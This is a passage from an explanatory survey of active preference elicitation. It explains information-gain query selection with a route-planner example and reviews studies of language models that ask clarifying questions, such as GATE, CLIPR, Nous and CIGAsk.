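If the traveller always picks the road they prefer, the answer "Route 1" rules out the last two sets. If they pick it only 90% of the time, the probability of each of the first two sets rises from 25% to 45%, and the probability of each of the last two falls to 5%.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains. For probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, so four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain candidate has 0. The expected information gain of a query is the average drop in entropy over the possible answers. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, trace this approach to choosing experiments back to work by Lindley in 1956. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

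$$\mathrm{EIG}(Q) = H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(\omega \mid q, Q)\big] = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

The second version is easier to calculate. It is the planner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the planner had the traveller's exact weights.

If answers are perfectly reliable, there is nothing to subtract. The choice between Routes 1 and 2 splits the four candidates two and two, and yields 1 bit. The choice between the coast road and the motorway splits them three and one. There is a 25% chance that the traveller picks the motorway, which would leave one candidate, and a 75% chance that they pick the coast road, which would leave three. On average, this query yields 0.81 bits. The roadworks query yields 0 bits, since all four candidates predict the same answer.

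If the traveller answers correctly 90% of the time, their mistakes account for 0.47 bits of the uncertainty in each answer. The yields fall to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for Routes 1 and 2, 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 for the coast road and motorway, and 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 for the roadworks.

The best second question depends on the first answer, which a fixed questionnaire can't take into account. If the traveller picked Route 1, the main uncertainty is between the first two sets of weights. Asking the traveller to choose between the coast road and the motorway helps separate these, so that query is now worth 0.53 bits, compared with 0.21 for repeating the first one. If the traveller picked Route 2, the same query is worth only 0.12 bits, because the two leading sets of weights both favour the coast road. The planner should then look for another pair of roads to ask about.

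Planning a whole series of questions in advance would be better still, but finding the best series is usually too hard to compute, so most systems choose one question at a time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a system picking from a finite list of queries gets at least 95% of the information in the best possible series if it asks three times as many questions, chosen one at a time.

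### When an uncertain answer teaches nothing

Some acquisition functions depend only on how hard an answer is to predict. Uncertainty sampling picks the query whose answer is least certain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes a version in which the system takes its single best estimate of the preference function and asks about the two options with the closest scores. The variation ratio is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, so it can't exceed 0.5 when there are two options.

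Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by volume removal. After an answer, the system multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that this candidate would have produced the answer, and leaves out the final step of Bayes' rule, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The total shrinks, and the system asks the question that should shrink it most. The expected reduction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[1 - P(q \mid Q, \omega)\big] = 1 - \sum_{q} P(q \mid Q)^2$$

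The next table compares these measures for a traveller who is right 90% of the time. It adds a fourth query about two versions of the coast road that differ by a single roundabout. The two versions have almost equal scores whatever the weights, so under the Bradley–Terry model the traveller is about equally likely to pick either.

| Query | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Variation ratio | Volume removal | Expected information gain (bits) |
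|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route 1 or Route 2** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Coast road or motorway** | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| **With or without roadworks** | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| **Two nearly identical roads** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The nearly identical roads tie for first place on three of the four measures, but the traveller's answer would give the planner no information. It would halve every candidate's weight, which removes a lot of "volume" but leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged. Expected information gain doesn't rank this pair first, because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the traveller's indifference. The other three measures don't separate that indifference from the planner's ignorance. With two options, they always rank queries in the same order, since each depends only on the predicted chance of the more likely answer.

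Bıyık and colleagues prove that no query scores higher under the volume removal formula than one whose options are identical. They also give a less extreme example, in which a robot with no information about how fast to move asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies. They attribute this to the search for the best query, which tends to get stuck before it finds the useless one, often on a more informative query.

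Both measures were tested on 100 simulated users in each of four environments, including a driving simulator and a robot arm. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning of the users' reward functions in all four, even when users could answer "about equal". *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain "standard for preference learning".

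### When to stop

Many experiments simply stop after a fixed number of questions. Bıyık and colleagues derive a rule instead. They give each query a cost *c*(*Q*), such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when even the best remaining query costs more than it is worth:

$$\max_{Q}\big[\mathrm{EIG}(Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0$$

Suppose a question must be worth more than 0.3 bits to justify asking it, and the planner can choose only from the three comparisons in the first table. If the traveller picks Route 1, the planner should next ask about the coast road and the motorway, a comparison worth 0.53 bits. If the traveller picks Route 2, the best remaining question is worth 0.21 bits, so the planner should stop.

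The planner can stop when no single question is worth asking, because no series of questions would be worth asking either. A particular answer can make another question more valuable, but a question's value doesn't rise on average. For example, the query about the coast road and motorway is worth 0.41 bits at the start. After the first answer it is worth either 0.53 or 0.12 bits, which averages 0.32.

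The harder part is deciding how many seconds of the traveller's time a bit of information is worth. Bits are also a poor measure of what the traveller gains. The answer "Route 2" leaves open whether scenery should have a weight of 0.5 or 0.6. Resolving that uncertainty doesn't help if Routes 1 and 2 are the only roads available today, but it still counts as information gain. It would not count under the objective of Li and colleagues, which weighs effort against wrong predictions.

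Zhao and Jun's rule is tied more closely to the decision the system has to make. The system must predict, for every pair of language model responses in a collection, which one people prefer. For each pair, it keeps a range of plausible values for the difference in scores, and the pair needs no more attention once the whole range lies on one side of zero. A range from 0.2 to 0.9 is wide but enough to tell which response is better, while a range from −0.05 to 0.1 is narrower but includes zero, so that pair still needs attention.

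This can save a lot of questions. Zhao and Jun consider a case with *d* unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference *ε* and the rest have a difference of 1. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of *d*/*ε*² answers, while theirs needs *d* + 1/*ε*². With 15 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is 1,500 compared with 115, leaving out constants and logarithms. Most of those 115 answers go towards settling the near-tie. A traveller would lose very little if a route planner got the near-tie wrong, so the planner could reasonably stop sooner.

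### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these formulas need a list of features before the first question. Handa and colleagues point out that earlier Bayesian methods assume the features are known in advance and easy to measure for each option, which is often untrue outside simple, structured tasks.

A missing feature can make the planner confidently wrong. Suppose a traveller loves scenery but gets carsick on winding roads, and the planner has no feature for bends. Asked to choose between the winding coast road and the motorway, the traveller picks the motorway. The only candidate that predicts this answer has weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.2 for scenery, so its probability rises from 25% to 75%. A similar answer to a second, similar question raises it to 96%. The planner will now recommend the safer Route 1 over the scenic Route 2, even if Route 2 is straight. More questions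 of the same kind would only raise that probability further, because Bayes' rule can't assign any probability to a preference that isn't among the candidates.

The model of how people answer matters just as much, and Bıyık and colleagues list the accuracy of this model as a limitation of their approach. The earlier calculation assumed that the traveller is right 90% of the time, however close the two roads are in value. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 5, answers are much less reliable when the roads are close. Asking about Routes 1 and 2 then yields only 0.05 bits, and asking about the coast road and motorway yields 0.06, so the best question has changed. Both yields are around a tenth or less of the earlier figure for Routes 1 and 2. A planner with the wrong model of how people answer can therefore ask the wrong question and read too much into the reply.

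People may also decline to answer. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) design surveys for whole populations and multiply each question's expected information gain by the estimated chance of a reply. If half of all travellers skipped a question worth 0.53 bits, it would count as 0.27 bits, less than a question worth 0.41 bits that everyone answers.

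Preferences may change while the system is learning them. *Action*, a textbook chapter on making decisions under uncertain preferences, notes that standard performance guarantees assume fixed preferences, and suggests giving older answers less weight when preferences change. It also warns that an overconfident posterior makes a system settle on one option too early. Answers from several people cause problems too. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained reward models on labels from a crowd, and none of the methods they compared predicted the labels well. They attribute this to disagreement among the people, and designed their own method for one person at a time.

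Finally, the system needs a good pool of options. With β at 5, the best query about real roads in the example yields 0.06 bits, so resolving the initial 2 bits of uncertainty would take more than 30 questions. A choice between a perfectly safe road with no scenery and a perfectly scenic road with no safety, equal in speed, would yield 0.32 bits. Such roads may not exist near the traveller, and a planner that invents them relies on people answering hypothetical questions honestly. Sadigh and colleagues' system generated new driving trajectories that obeyed the physics of the car. For each simulated task, Bıyık and colleagues searched among 500,000 randomly generated queries. Larger pools contain better questions but take longer to search, because the system has to consider every possible answer to every query.

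### How much better than random?

The benefit of choosing questions depends on how much the questions in the pool differ in how informative they are. In the example with 90% reliable answers, picking one of the first three queries at random yields 0.31 bits on average, compared with 0.53 for the best. If only five pairs in a hundred yielded 0.53 bits and the rest were as uninformative as the roadworks query, a random pick would average 0.03. If every pair were about equally informative, choosing between them would use computing time for little gain.

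In early work, Sadigh and colleagues reported that their active method learned faster than non-active methods in simulated driving. But *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists conditions in which active methods may do no better than random selection, or even worse. These include having little data at the start, choosing many queries at once, and testing on data that differ from the training data. It adds that the reported performance of random selection can vary by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, so comparisons based on a single run are unreliable.

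In one of the more careful tests, Zhou and Biyik trained neural networks to predict preferences between short clips of simulated movement, on 12 tasks such as running, navigating a maze and twirling a pen. Each method began with eight labelled comparisons and then received 60 more from a pool of 150,000, chosen either at random or by expected information gain. A simulated person answered them, making mistakes roughly 5% to 15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik repeated every test with 12 random seeds and compared five ways of representing the network's uncertainty. Their measure is higher when a network predicts new comparisons well and learns to do so early.

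| How the system represents uncertainty | Average gain over random selection | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble of five networks** | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| **Laplace approximation** | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| **Sampling the network's last layer** | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| **Zhou and Biyik's method** | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| **Dropout** | −0.02 | 0.825 |

A low *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gain. The ensemble clearly benefited from choosing its questions, while Zhou and Biyik conclude that their own method was "unable to outperform" its random version. Their method still tied with sampling the last layer for the best overall results. With active selection, it beat the active ensemble by 0.05, which implies that even its random version was about 0.04 ahead. In this experiment, learning well from each answer mattered more than choosing the questions. The acquisition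 function also made a difference. Of the three they tried, only information gain did at least about as well as random selection with all five methods.

The results are weaker for training language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters to be more harmless, more helpful or better at following instructions. During training, each model wrote several responses to a prompt, and an AI judge picked the better of two. Choosing the pairs actively brought almost no improvement over choosing them at random, and sometimes made the results worse. It also took about 20 times as long per round of training.

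The one exception was the harmlessness task, where some runs of the small model Gemma-2B collapsed when the pairs were random. With one of the judges, random selection lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.55 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left them almost unchanged. This protection helped the stronger models much less.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which differs greatly from expected information gain. It first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are most uncertain, and then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in reward. The model can often already predict the answer for those pairs. The study is therefore good evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence about whether to ask a traveller the question that best separates a few sets of weights.

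A later experiment found a small benefit from active selection. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares active and random selection when a system has to serve several groups with different preferences. It reports distortion, a ratio that is 1 when a group does as well as possible and higher when it does worse. For the worst-off group, active selection lowered distortion from 1.0913 to 1.0795 in a study of coffee ratings and from 1.0986 to 1.0695 in a study of text completions, reducing the excess above 1 by about 13% and 30%.

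In the study of text completions, the active method needed only 674 comparisons to marginally exceed the random method's final result. In the coffee study, it had no consistent advantage early on. The two methods also scaled their scores differently, so the choice of questions may not explain all of the improvement.

A poor acquisition function can do worse than choosing questions at random. Zhao and Jun built an artificial test with 100 pairs of options, 60 with large differences in score and 40 with close scores. Uncertainty sampling asked mostly about the close pairs, which all gave much the same information, and left many of the easy pairs unsettled. After 20,000 answers, it had settled fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. On real comparisons of chatbot responses, it started slowly but eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's own method, which did best.

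None of these comparisons starts from an instruction. Oh and colleagues suspect active selection helped so little because their models had already learned so much before training began. An instruction could have a similar effect on a route planner by ruling out most weights before the first question. But it could also make selection more valuable. If the traveller has already said they want safety and scenery, the planner can predict their choice between most random pairs of roads, and only a few pairs will show how much safety they would give up for a better view.

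## Can a model ask good questions without an explicit selection rule?

Calculating expected information gain requires a list of features, probabilities and a model of how people answer. A language model can ask a question without any of these. Its training data includes a lot of text about travel, so it may ask about icy passes or carsick passengers even if the planner's engineers never thought of them. But nobody scores its questions before it asks them. Researchers have tried to get good questions anyway by prompting or training models to ask them.

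### Telling the model to ask

Li and colleagues call their interviewing method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. At each turn, GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the questions and answers so far, and an instruction to write the most informative next question, which has to be easy to understand and about something new. GPT-4 doesn't have to compare candidate questions or calculate what each would reveal. The interview ends after five minutes, so GPT-4 doesn't have to judge when to stop either.

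The researchers tested three kinds of question. For a system that recommends articles, they look like this:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| **An example to judge** | Would you read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine"? |
| **Yes or no** | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? |
| **Open-ended** | What do you like doing in your free time, and why? |

People could answer all three kinds at any length. In early trials, the researchers let people chat freely with the model, but it sometimes repeated itself, became incoherent or kept following up on the user's latest remark until the conversation drifted from the task.

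The main experiment assigned each of 388 people one method and one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when (if ever) it is right to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. Some people answered GPT-4's questions. Others spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences, as they might in an ordinary prompt. For articles only, two more groups labelled real articles as interesting or not. One group saw articles chosen at random, and the other saw articles taken in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles.

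Everyone then judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses as test cases. GPT-4 read what each person had told it and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it gave an article 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person wanted to read the article and 0.2 when they didn't. The researchers tracked how far this score rose with each minute of the interview. Their main measure is the area under the curve of that increase over time, which is larger when the score rises early.

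All three kinds of question improved on the guesses GPT-4 made without any information, although for email addresses only the examples did so by a statistically significant margin. For articles and email addresses, open-ended questions beat every approach that didn't use generated questions, and for stealing bread they roughly matched the written paragraphs. In the 2023 version of the paper, Li and colleagues also report that questions beat written paragraphs in 6 out of 10 settings by the plain score and 7 out of 10 by the time-based measure. It is unclear what the ten settings are, since three kinds of question in three subjects make nine. The 2025 version drops the counts.

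The questions do better on the time-based measure than on the final score. After the full five minutes, they were still generally ahead, but often not by a significant margin. The researchers conclude that questions draw out useful information sooner and then add little more. That would suit a traveller willing to spend one minute with a route planner better than one willing to spend five.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a formula would have picked better questions than GPT-4. Its active learning method took articles from the 15 clusters in turn, regardless of the person's earlier answers. GPT-4's questions therefore beat a fixed rotation, which is a much weaker baseline than expected information gain.

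### Where the answers mislead

The written paragraphs slightly lowered GPT-4's accuracy on email addresses, possibly because some people described rules that they didn't follow. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

Questions don't remove this danger. One participant answered "no" to the model's question about whether an address should contain at least one dot after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". When the researchers reran the predictions with GPT-4o, a newer model, it predicted from the "no" that the person would reject this address, while GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept it. The person may have meant only that a dot isn't required, in which case they were consistent and the question was ambiguous, though Li and colleagues call the answer noisy. With GPT-4o making the predictions, open-ended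 questions lost their lead on email addresses but kept it on articles.

People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. Judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest. Each person tried only one method, so these ratings compare different people. There may be a trade-off between ease and quality, since open-ended questions gave the strongest results overall but were not the easiest to answer.

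Writers also overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage 5.3 on average before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Among those who wrote about stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This supports having the system ask questions, because a traveller who believes their instruction is complete won't volunteer anything more.

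The worst interview in the paper came from Mixtral, an open model that the researchers tried in place of GPT-4. Although the prompt explicitly called for breadth over depth, Mixtral responded to a user's mention of post-apocalyptic fiction by asking about it for more than ten turns, on topics from food storage to education in reimagined societies. When the user finally asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked how running builds resilience in emergencies. Mixtral's questions still led to predictions about as good on average as those from GPT-4's, so good average results don't rule out some very poor conversations.

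### Guessing games

A good prediction at the end of an interview could come from good questions or from clever interpretation of the answers. Guessing games make the two easier to tell apart because there is one right answer to find. But they are less informative about preferences, which a person may not know or may describe badly.

In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), one language model tried to identify an everyday object by questioning a second model that knew what it was. A third model blocked questions that would reveal the answer outright, such as "What is the object?" The guesser had 50 turns and no list of possible objects. Across 858 objects, Llama-3.3 70B succeeded 39.4% of the time.

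The model chose its questions badly. Only 5.9% were open-ended, although open-ended questions were more informative on average. It also tended to go through near-identical options one at a time, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Success rose to 80.0% when the researchers banned two questions of the same type in a row, and to 97.4% when they required open-ended questions for everything except direct guesses. With the open-ended requirement, the average number of questions in successful games fell from 23.3 to 8.3. The same requirement raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.1% to 98.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 74.1% to 87.3%. Two volunteers who were new to the game had a success rate of 88.8% with no restrictions.

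These models evidently could ask good questions but didn't by default. Giving the weakest model a rule about the form of its questions helped more than switching to either of the others would have. Current models may need less instruction. Whether open-ended questions work well also depends on who is answering. A language model can easily explain what a corkscrew is for, but a traveller may have no idea how they weigh safety against scenery and could find it much easier to choose between two roads.

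Hutson and colleagues also estimated how much each answer changed a separate model's beliefs about the object. Games in which this estimate was one standard deviation higher were 43% shorter. The guesser had no access to the estimate, so the result is a correlation, but it suggests that a system could benefit from scoring its questions before asking them.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Game of Thought*, tested that more directly with a game that has a known list of items and allows only yes-or-no questions. In the simplest version, GPT-4.1 writes the next question directly. In another, it picks from several candidate questions written by a language model. An earlier method, Uncertainty of Thought, looks up to three questions ahead and picks the candidate with the highest expected information gain, assuming that all items are equally likely. The paper's own method also looks ahead, but it assumes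 that an opponent has picked the item that is hardest to find, and it randomizes its questions so that no single item is always hard to find. The table shows how many questions each method needed for its hardest item.

| List | GPT-4.1 writes a question | GPT-4.1 picks a candidate | Information-gain search | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **136 common items** | 13.8 | 12.9 | 11 | 10.2 |
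| **128 items, mostly animals** | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13 | 11.8 |
| **25 cat and dog breeds** | 7.8 | 9.3 | 9 | 7.4 |
| **100 diseases** | 16.8 | 16.2 | 13 | 12.2 |
| **59 car faults** | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9 | 7.9 |

Plain prompting did worse than both searches on four of the five lists. In the second column, GPT-4.1 chose from the same stored candidates as the searches, yet it needed up to 3.2 more questions than the information-gain search. This suggests that the model could write useful questions but was worse at picking among them. The searches also had the advantage of simulating answers several steps ahead, which takes many more calls to the language model.

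On the breeds, plain prompting beat the information-gain search. Information gain is meant to give a good result on average and can leave one item very hard to find, so this result doesn't contradict the case for it. Cui and colleagues also measured the average number of questions for the diseases, using a different model. There, both searches beat prompting and were close to each other.

When the researchers prompted the model to split the remaining items as evenly as possible, it asked questions like whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M. That question is close to ideal for gaining information, but a patient who doesn't know what disease they have can't answer it. The researchers had to instruct the model to avoid such questions.

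### Asking until the preferences seem settled

Neither GATE nor these games require the model to work out what it still doesn't know about a person. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, build this into a system called CLIPR, which they published in May 2026. It starts with a small set of typical requests and the actions that could satisfy them, such as a request for a drink when the kitchen has iced tea, hot coffee and cola. It doesn't know which action the user would prefer. The interview then goes as follows:

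1. The language model looks for dimensions on which the actions differ, such as temperature, sweetness or caffeine.
2. It sets aside the dimensions that the conversation has already settled.
3. It asks about one of those that remain.
4. It repeats these steps until it judges that it knows enough, or until it reaches a limit on the number of questions.
5. It turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as always serving drinks cold.

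The sample requests keep the questions relevant. If none of the drinks contains alcohol, the model has no reason to ask about alcohol. But the system depends heavily on the model's judgement. The prompt template in the paper's appendix is simpler than the steps suggest. It contains the sample requests, the limit on messages and an instruction to learn all relevant preferences, and the model adds a marker to its message when it decides it has learned enough. The template does not require the model to write a list of unsettled dimensions, and no calculation checks whether the model stopped too early.

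The traveller's instruction mentions safety, scenery and speed, so a model without an explicit selection rule could reasonably treat all three as settled and stop asking questions without knowing whether to pick Route 1 or Route 2.

CLIPR can ask more questions after it starts making decisions, and at this stage it has an explicit rule for when to consider asking. It tracks how often the user accepts its decisions, and considers a follow-up question if this accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its past average. With an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the threshold would be 71%. The language model then decides whether the failures justify a question, what to ask, and whether the answer justifies a new rule. CLIPR adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since its last review.

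The researchers compared CLIPR with other methods on three sets of tasks for household robots. The CIPHER method learns from the user's corrections after each decision.

| Tasks | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER (better version) | Examples with correct answers | No preference information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AmbiK: kitchen requests** | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 82.8% | 50.3% |
| **Housekeep: putting objects away** | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 38.1% | 28.0% |
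| **Mobile Manipulation: fetching objects** | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 27.4% | 30.8% |

These are averages over four language models, with another model playing the user from a fixed, invented profile. CLIPR beat GATE on all three, by 7 to 19 points. The lead can't be credited to CLIPR's questions alone, because CLIPR was also told whether each of its decisions was right and, if not, which action the user wanted, while GATE had only its interview. The paper is also inconsistent about the length of the interviews. It gives CLIPR's limit as 10 exchanges in one place, but elsewhere says that GATE had 15 to match CLIPR. On AmbiK, CLIPR did no better than a model that asked no questions but saw the correct answers to the sample requests.

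The abstract also reports up to 96% fewer calls to the language model. That figure compares CLIPR with CIPHER, which keeps learning from every decision, so it doesn't mean that CLIPR makes fewer calls than GATE.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on kitchen tasks. CLIPR and GATE could each ask up to five open-ended questions. On tasks similar to the samples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On tasks with new objects or settings, CLIPR and GATE were almost equal, at 87.3% and 85.3%. With a simulated user, GATE scored higher than CLIPR on the familiar tasks, 100% to 94.6%. There were only 14 familiar tasks, which may explain some of this inconsistency.

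Participants rated CLIPR as less effort and less frustrating than the other two, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately. Users can spot a mistake in a list of rules before the system acts on it, as they can with a list of weights, but this is harder with a transcript. The rules also worked fairly well when Hyk and Saisubramanian passed them from one language model to another. The results support writing preferences down and checking them against later decisions more strongly than they support CLIPR's way of choosing questions.

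### Training a model to ask

A prompt can only bring out behaviour the model already has. Training can change that behaviour, but someone has to define what makes a question good. STaR-GATE, an early method from 2024, judges questions by how the conversation turns out. It has a model hold practice conversations, then trains the model on those that end well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, point out that this method does not assess questions individually. Suppose the planner asks a traveller about roadworks, which reveals nothing, and then about Routes 1 and 2, which settles the matter. The conversation ends well, so the model learns to ask both questions.

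*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) instead creates training examples by working backwards from a complete profile of someone's taste in films. A large model sorts the profile from general facts to specific ones and writes a question about each. One profile includes favourite genres, favourite directors and a limited interest in animated musical dramas. The program removes the remark about musicals and pairs the shortened profile with the question that would recover that remark. It then removes the directors, and continues until nothing is left. Each step produces one training example, with a partial profile as the input and the next question to ask as the correct output.

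The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 7B, on these examples and then had it interview simulated users, starting from an empty profile and asking up to ten questions. They compared the profile it rebuilt with the true one using ROUGE and BLEU, two standard measures of text overlap on which 1 is a perfect match. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The model also learned to ask about genres and decades first, and about humour and special effects later.

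That order is sensible, but it is based on how general each topic is, not how uncertain the answer is. If nearly everyone who likes a certain genre also likes the same decade, asking about the decade adds little information, yet the training examples would still include the question. The measures have a similar weakness because they give credit for any recovered detail, even one that would never change which film to recommend. The study involved no real users and didn't compare the trained model's questions with those of a larger prompted model.

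Nous, the diagram assistant of Sun and colleagues, comes much closer to the formulas for choosing queries. Its initial probabilities for each feature of a diagram, taken from published figures, also determine the reward for a question during training:

$$r = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{settled}} H(V_i)$$

Here *H*(*V*ᵢ) is the entropy of feature *i* before the question, and the sum covers the features that the answer settles. If 70% of figures run from left to right and the rest from top to bottom, a question that settles the layout gains 0.88 bits. If 95% of figures have a white background, a question about the background gains only 0.29 bits, because the answer was already easy to predict.

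The training data came from several models that each proposed a question at the same point in a conversation. A simulated user answered from the specification of a real figure, and the formula scored the results. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then learned to favour the high-scoring questions. After training, the model writes questions without using the formula, until it ends the interview by writing a full description of the diagram.

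| Model | Questions asked | Bits after 5 questions | Bits after 10 questions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nous** | 20.3 | 66.6 | 99.1 | 120.5 |
| **GPT-5, with examples in the prompt** | 22.6 | 60.4 | 77.4 | 93.5 |
| **GPT-5, without examples** | 26.5 | 43.2 | 59.7 | 84.8 |

With examples in its prompt, GPT-5 nearly matched Nous for the first five questions, then fell behind. GATE's interviews similarly gained little after a quick start. Nous's lead in the table is unsurprising because it was trained on the same quantity that the table reports. Human judges provided better evidence by comparing images generated from the models' final descriptions. With one image generator, Nous won 68% of its comparisons against the other models, and GPT-5 with examples won 45%.

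The choice of reward mattered a great deal. Sun and colleagues trained another version that earned one point for every feature settled, however predictable the feature was. It finished with 97.1 bits after 13.6 questions, fewer bits than Nous had after 10, and won only 28% of its picture comparisons.

Ten real people also used Nous. They needed an average of 17.3 questions when starting from nothing and 7.6 when they first wrote a draft description, with almost no loss in diagram quality. This is one of the few results that show an instruction and a questioner working together. The instruction replaced more than half of the questions, and the rest covered what it left out.

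### Learning when to keep quiet

Every question takes the user some effort to answer, so a model also has to learn when not to ask. CIGAsk, a system by Li, Wu and Meng, is trained for this separately. Its tasks are factual. For example, a user asks about a company's tax losses with one year in mind, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can either ask which year the user means or answer straight away.

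One reward covers how useful a question is. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is ln 3, or 1.1, which the researchers multiply by 0.3. The copy stays frozen so that the standard doesn't shift while the model is learning. A second reward covers whether to ask at all:

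| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **The request is ambiguous** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **The request is clear** | −0.3 | 0 |

On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked a clarifying question on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, when given a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, asked less often on ambiguous requests (32.9%) than on clear ones (41.0%). Prompting the base model to ask every time produced worse answers than never asking. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, and a current frontier model would probably judge ambiguity better from a prompt alone.

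Even after training, about three in five of the model's questions would be unnecessary. About 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the model would ask a clarifying question for 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

This training signal would also be harder to obtain for preferences, because it requires a correct answer to each request and a label for whether the request was ambiguous. A correct answer about tax losses can be read from a table, but only the traveller can say which road was right for them. Trainers can instead use simulated users with invented preferences, though these aren't always reliable stand-ins. When Li and colleagues had language models play the participants in their experiment, the results broadly predicted which methods worked best with real people for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions.

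### Does a trained habit count as a querying strategy?

A querying strategy needs a stated rule. GATE's prompt instructs the model to ask the most informative question but gives no way to identify it. CLIPR comes closer to a stated rule because it has a criterion that a person can understand, but only the model judges whether a dimension is settled.

Nous is the hardest case. Its designers wrote down an exact rule, and its questions reflect that rule well enough to beat those of a much stronger prompted model. Its questions also depend on the user's earlier answers. If all that matters is that users get well-chosen questions, Nous has most of what a querying strategy should provide.

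The model has no selection rule that anyone can inspect or adjust while it is running. An engineer can't see how its question scored against the alternatives, or whether it stopped because little was left to learn or because training conversations tended to end around that point. A version of Nous trained only on the highest-scoring questions stopped after 17.1 questions with 94.3 bits, and nothing in its behaviour would have warned a user that it had missed so much.

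The difference also matters when circumstances change. A planner that learned to ask questions from the trips of city commuters, who rarely care about scenery, may ask holidaymakers poor questions, and correcting this could take new data and more training. A planner that scores its questions during the conversation, as Handa and colleagues' OPEN and the more recent BED-LLM do, can switch to a new set of probabilities immediately. It can also penalise each question more heavily when a traveller is in a hurry. But it has to do these calculations before every question, while a trained model only has to write the question.

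## How do methods put an explicit selection rule around a language model?

A planner that scores its own questions has to interpret what the traveller writes and keep consistent probabilities over many possible preferences. Language models are good at interpreting text but poor at keeping probabilities consistent. Ford and colleagues found that the models' judgements about a person don't fit any single preference function. Bayes' rule keeps the probabilities consistent, but it requires numerical inputs rather than sentences.

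Several research groups have therefore split the work between two models. A language model supplies the features that might matter, an initial guess about their importance, and the wording of the questions. A separate probabilistic model tracks how likely each candidate preference function is and uses those probabilities to choose the next query. The systems differ mainly in how much they rely on the language model.

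### MAPLE's starting guess

Mahmud and colleagues built MAPLE as their answer to the methods they criticise. Its preference function is a weighted sum over concepts with names in plain English, like the traveller's weights for safety, scenery and speed. The route planner has ten of these concepts, including battery use, nearby charging stations and how well a road suits an autopilot. A conversation goes as follows:

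1. A language model reads the instruction, the list of concepts and some sample answers, and returns a weight for each concept. The system repeats the request to get a varied set of answers.
2. The system turns these answers into starting probabilities.
3. It ranks pairs of stored routes by how uncertain the person's choice between them is.
4. A language model goes down the ten highest-ranked pairs and judges whether this person could answer each one. The system asks about the first pair that passes, or about the top-ranked pair if none does.
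5. The person picks a route, and can add an explanation or say that the question was too hard.
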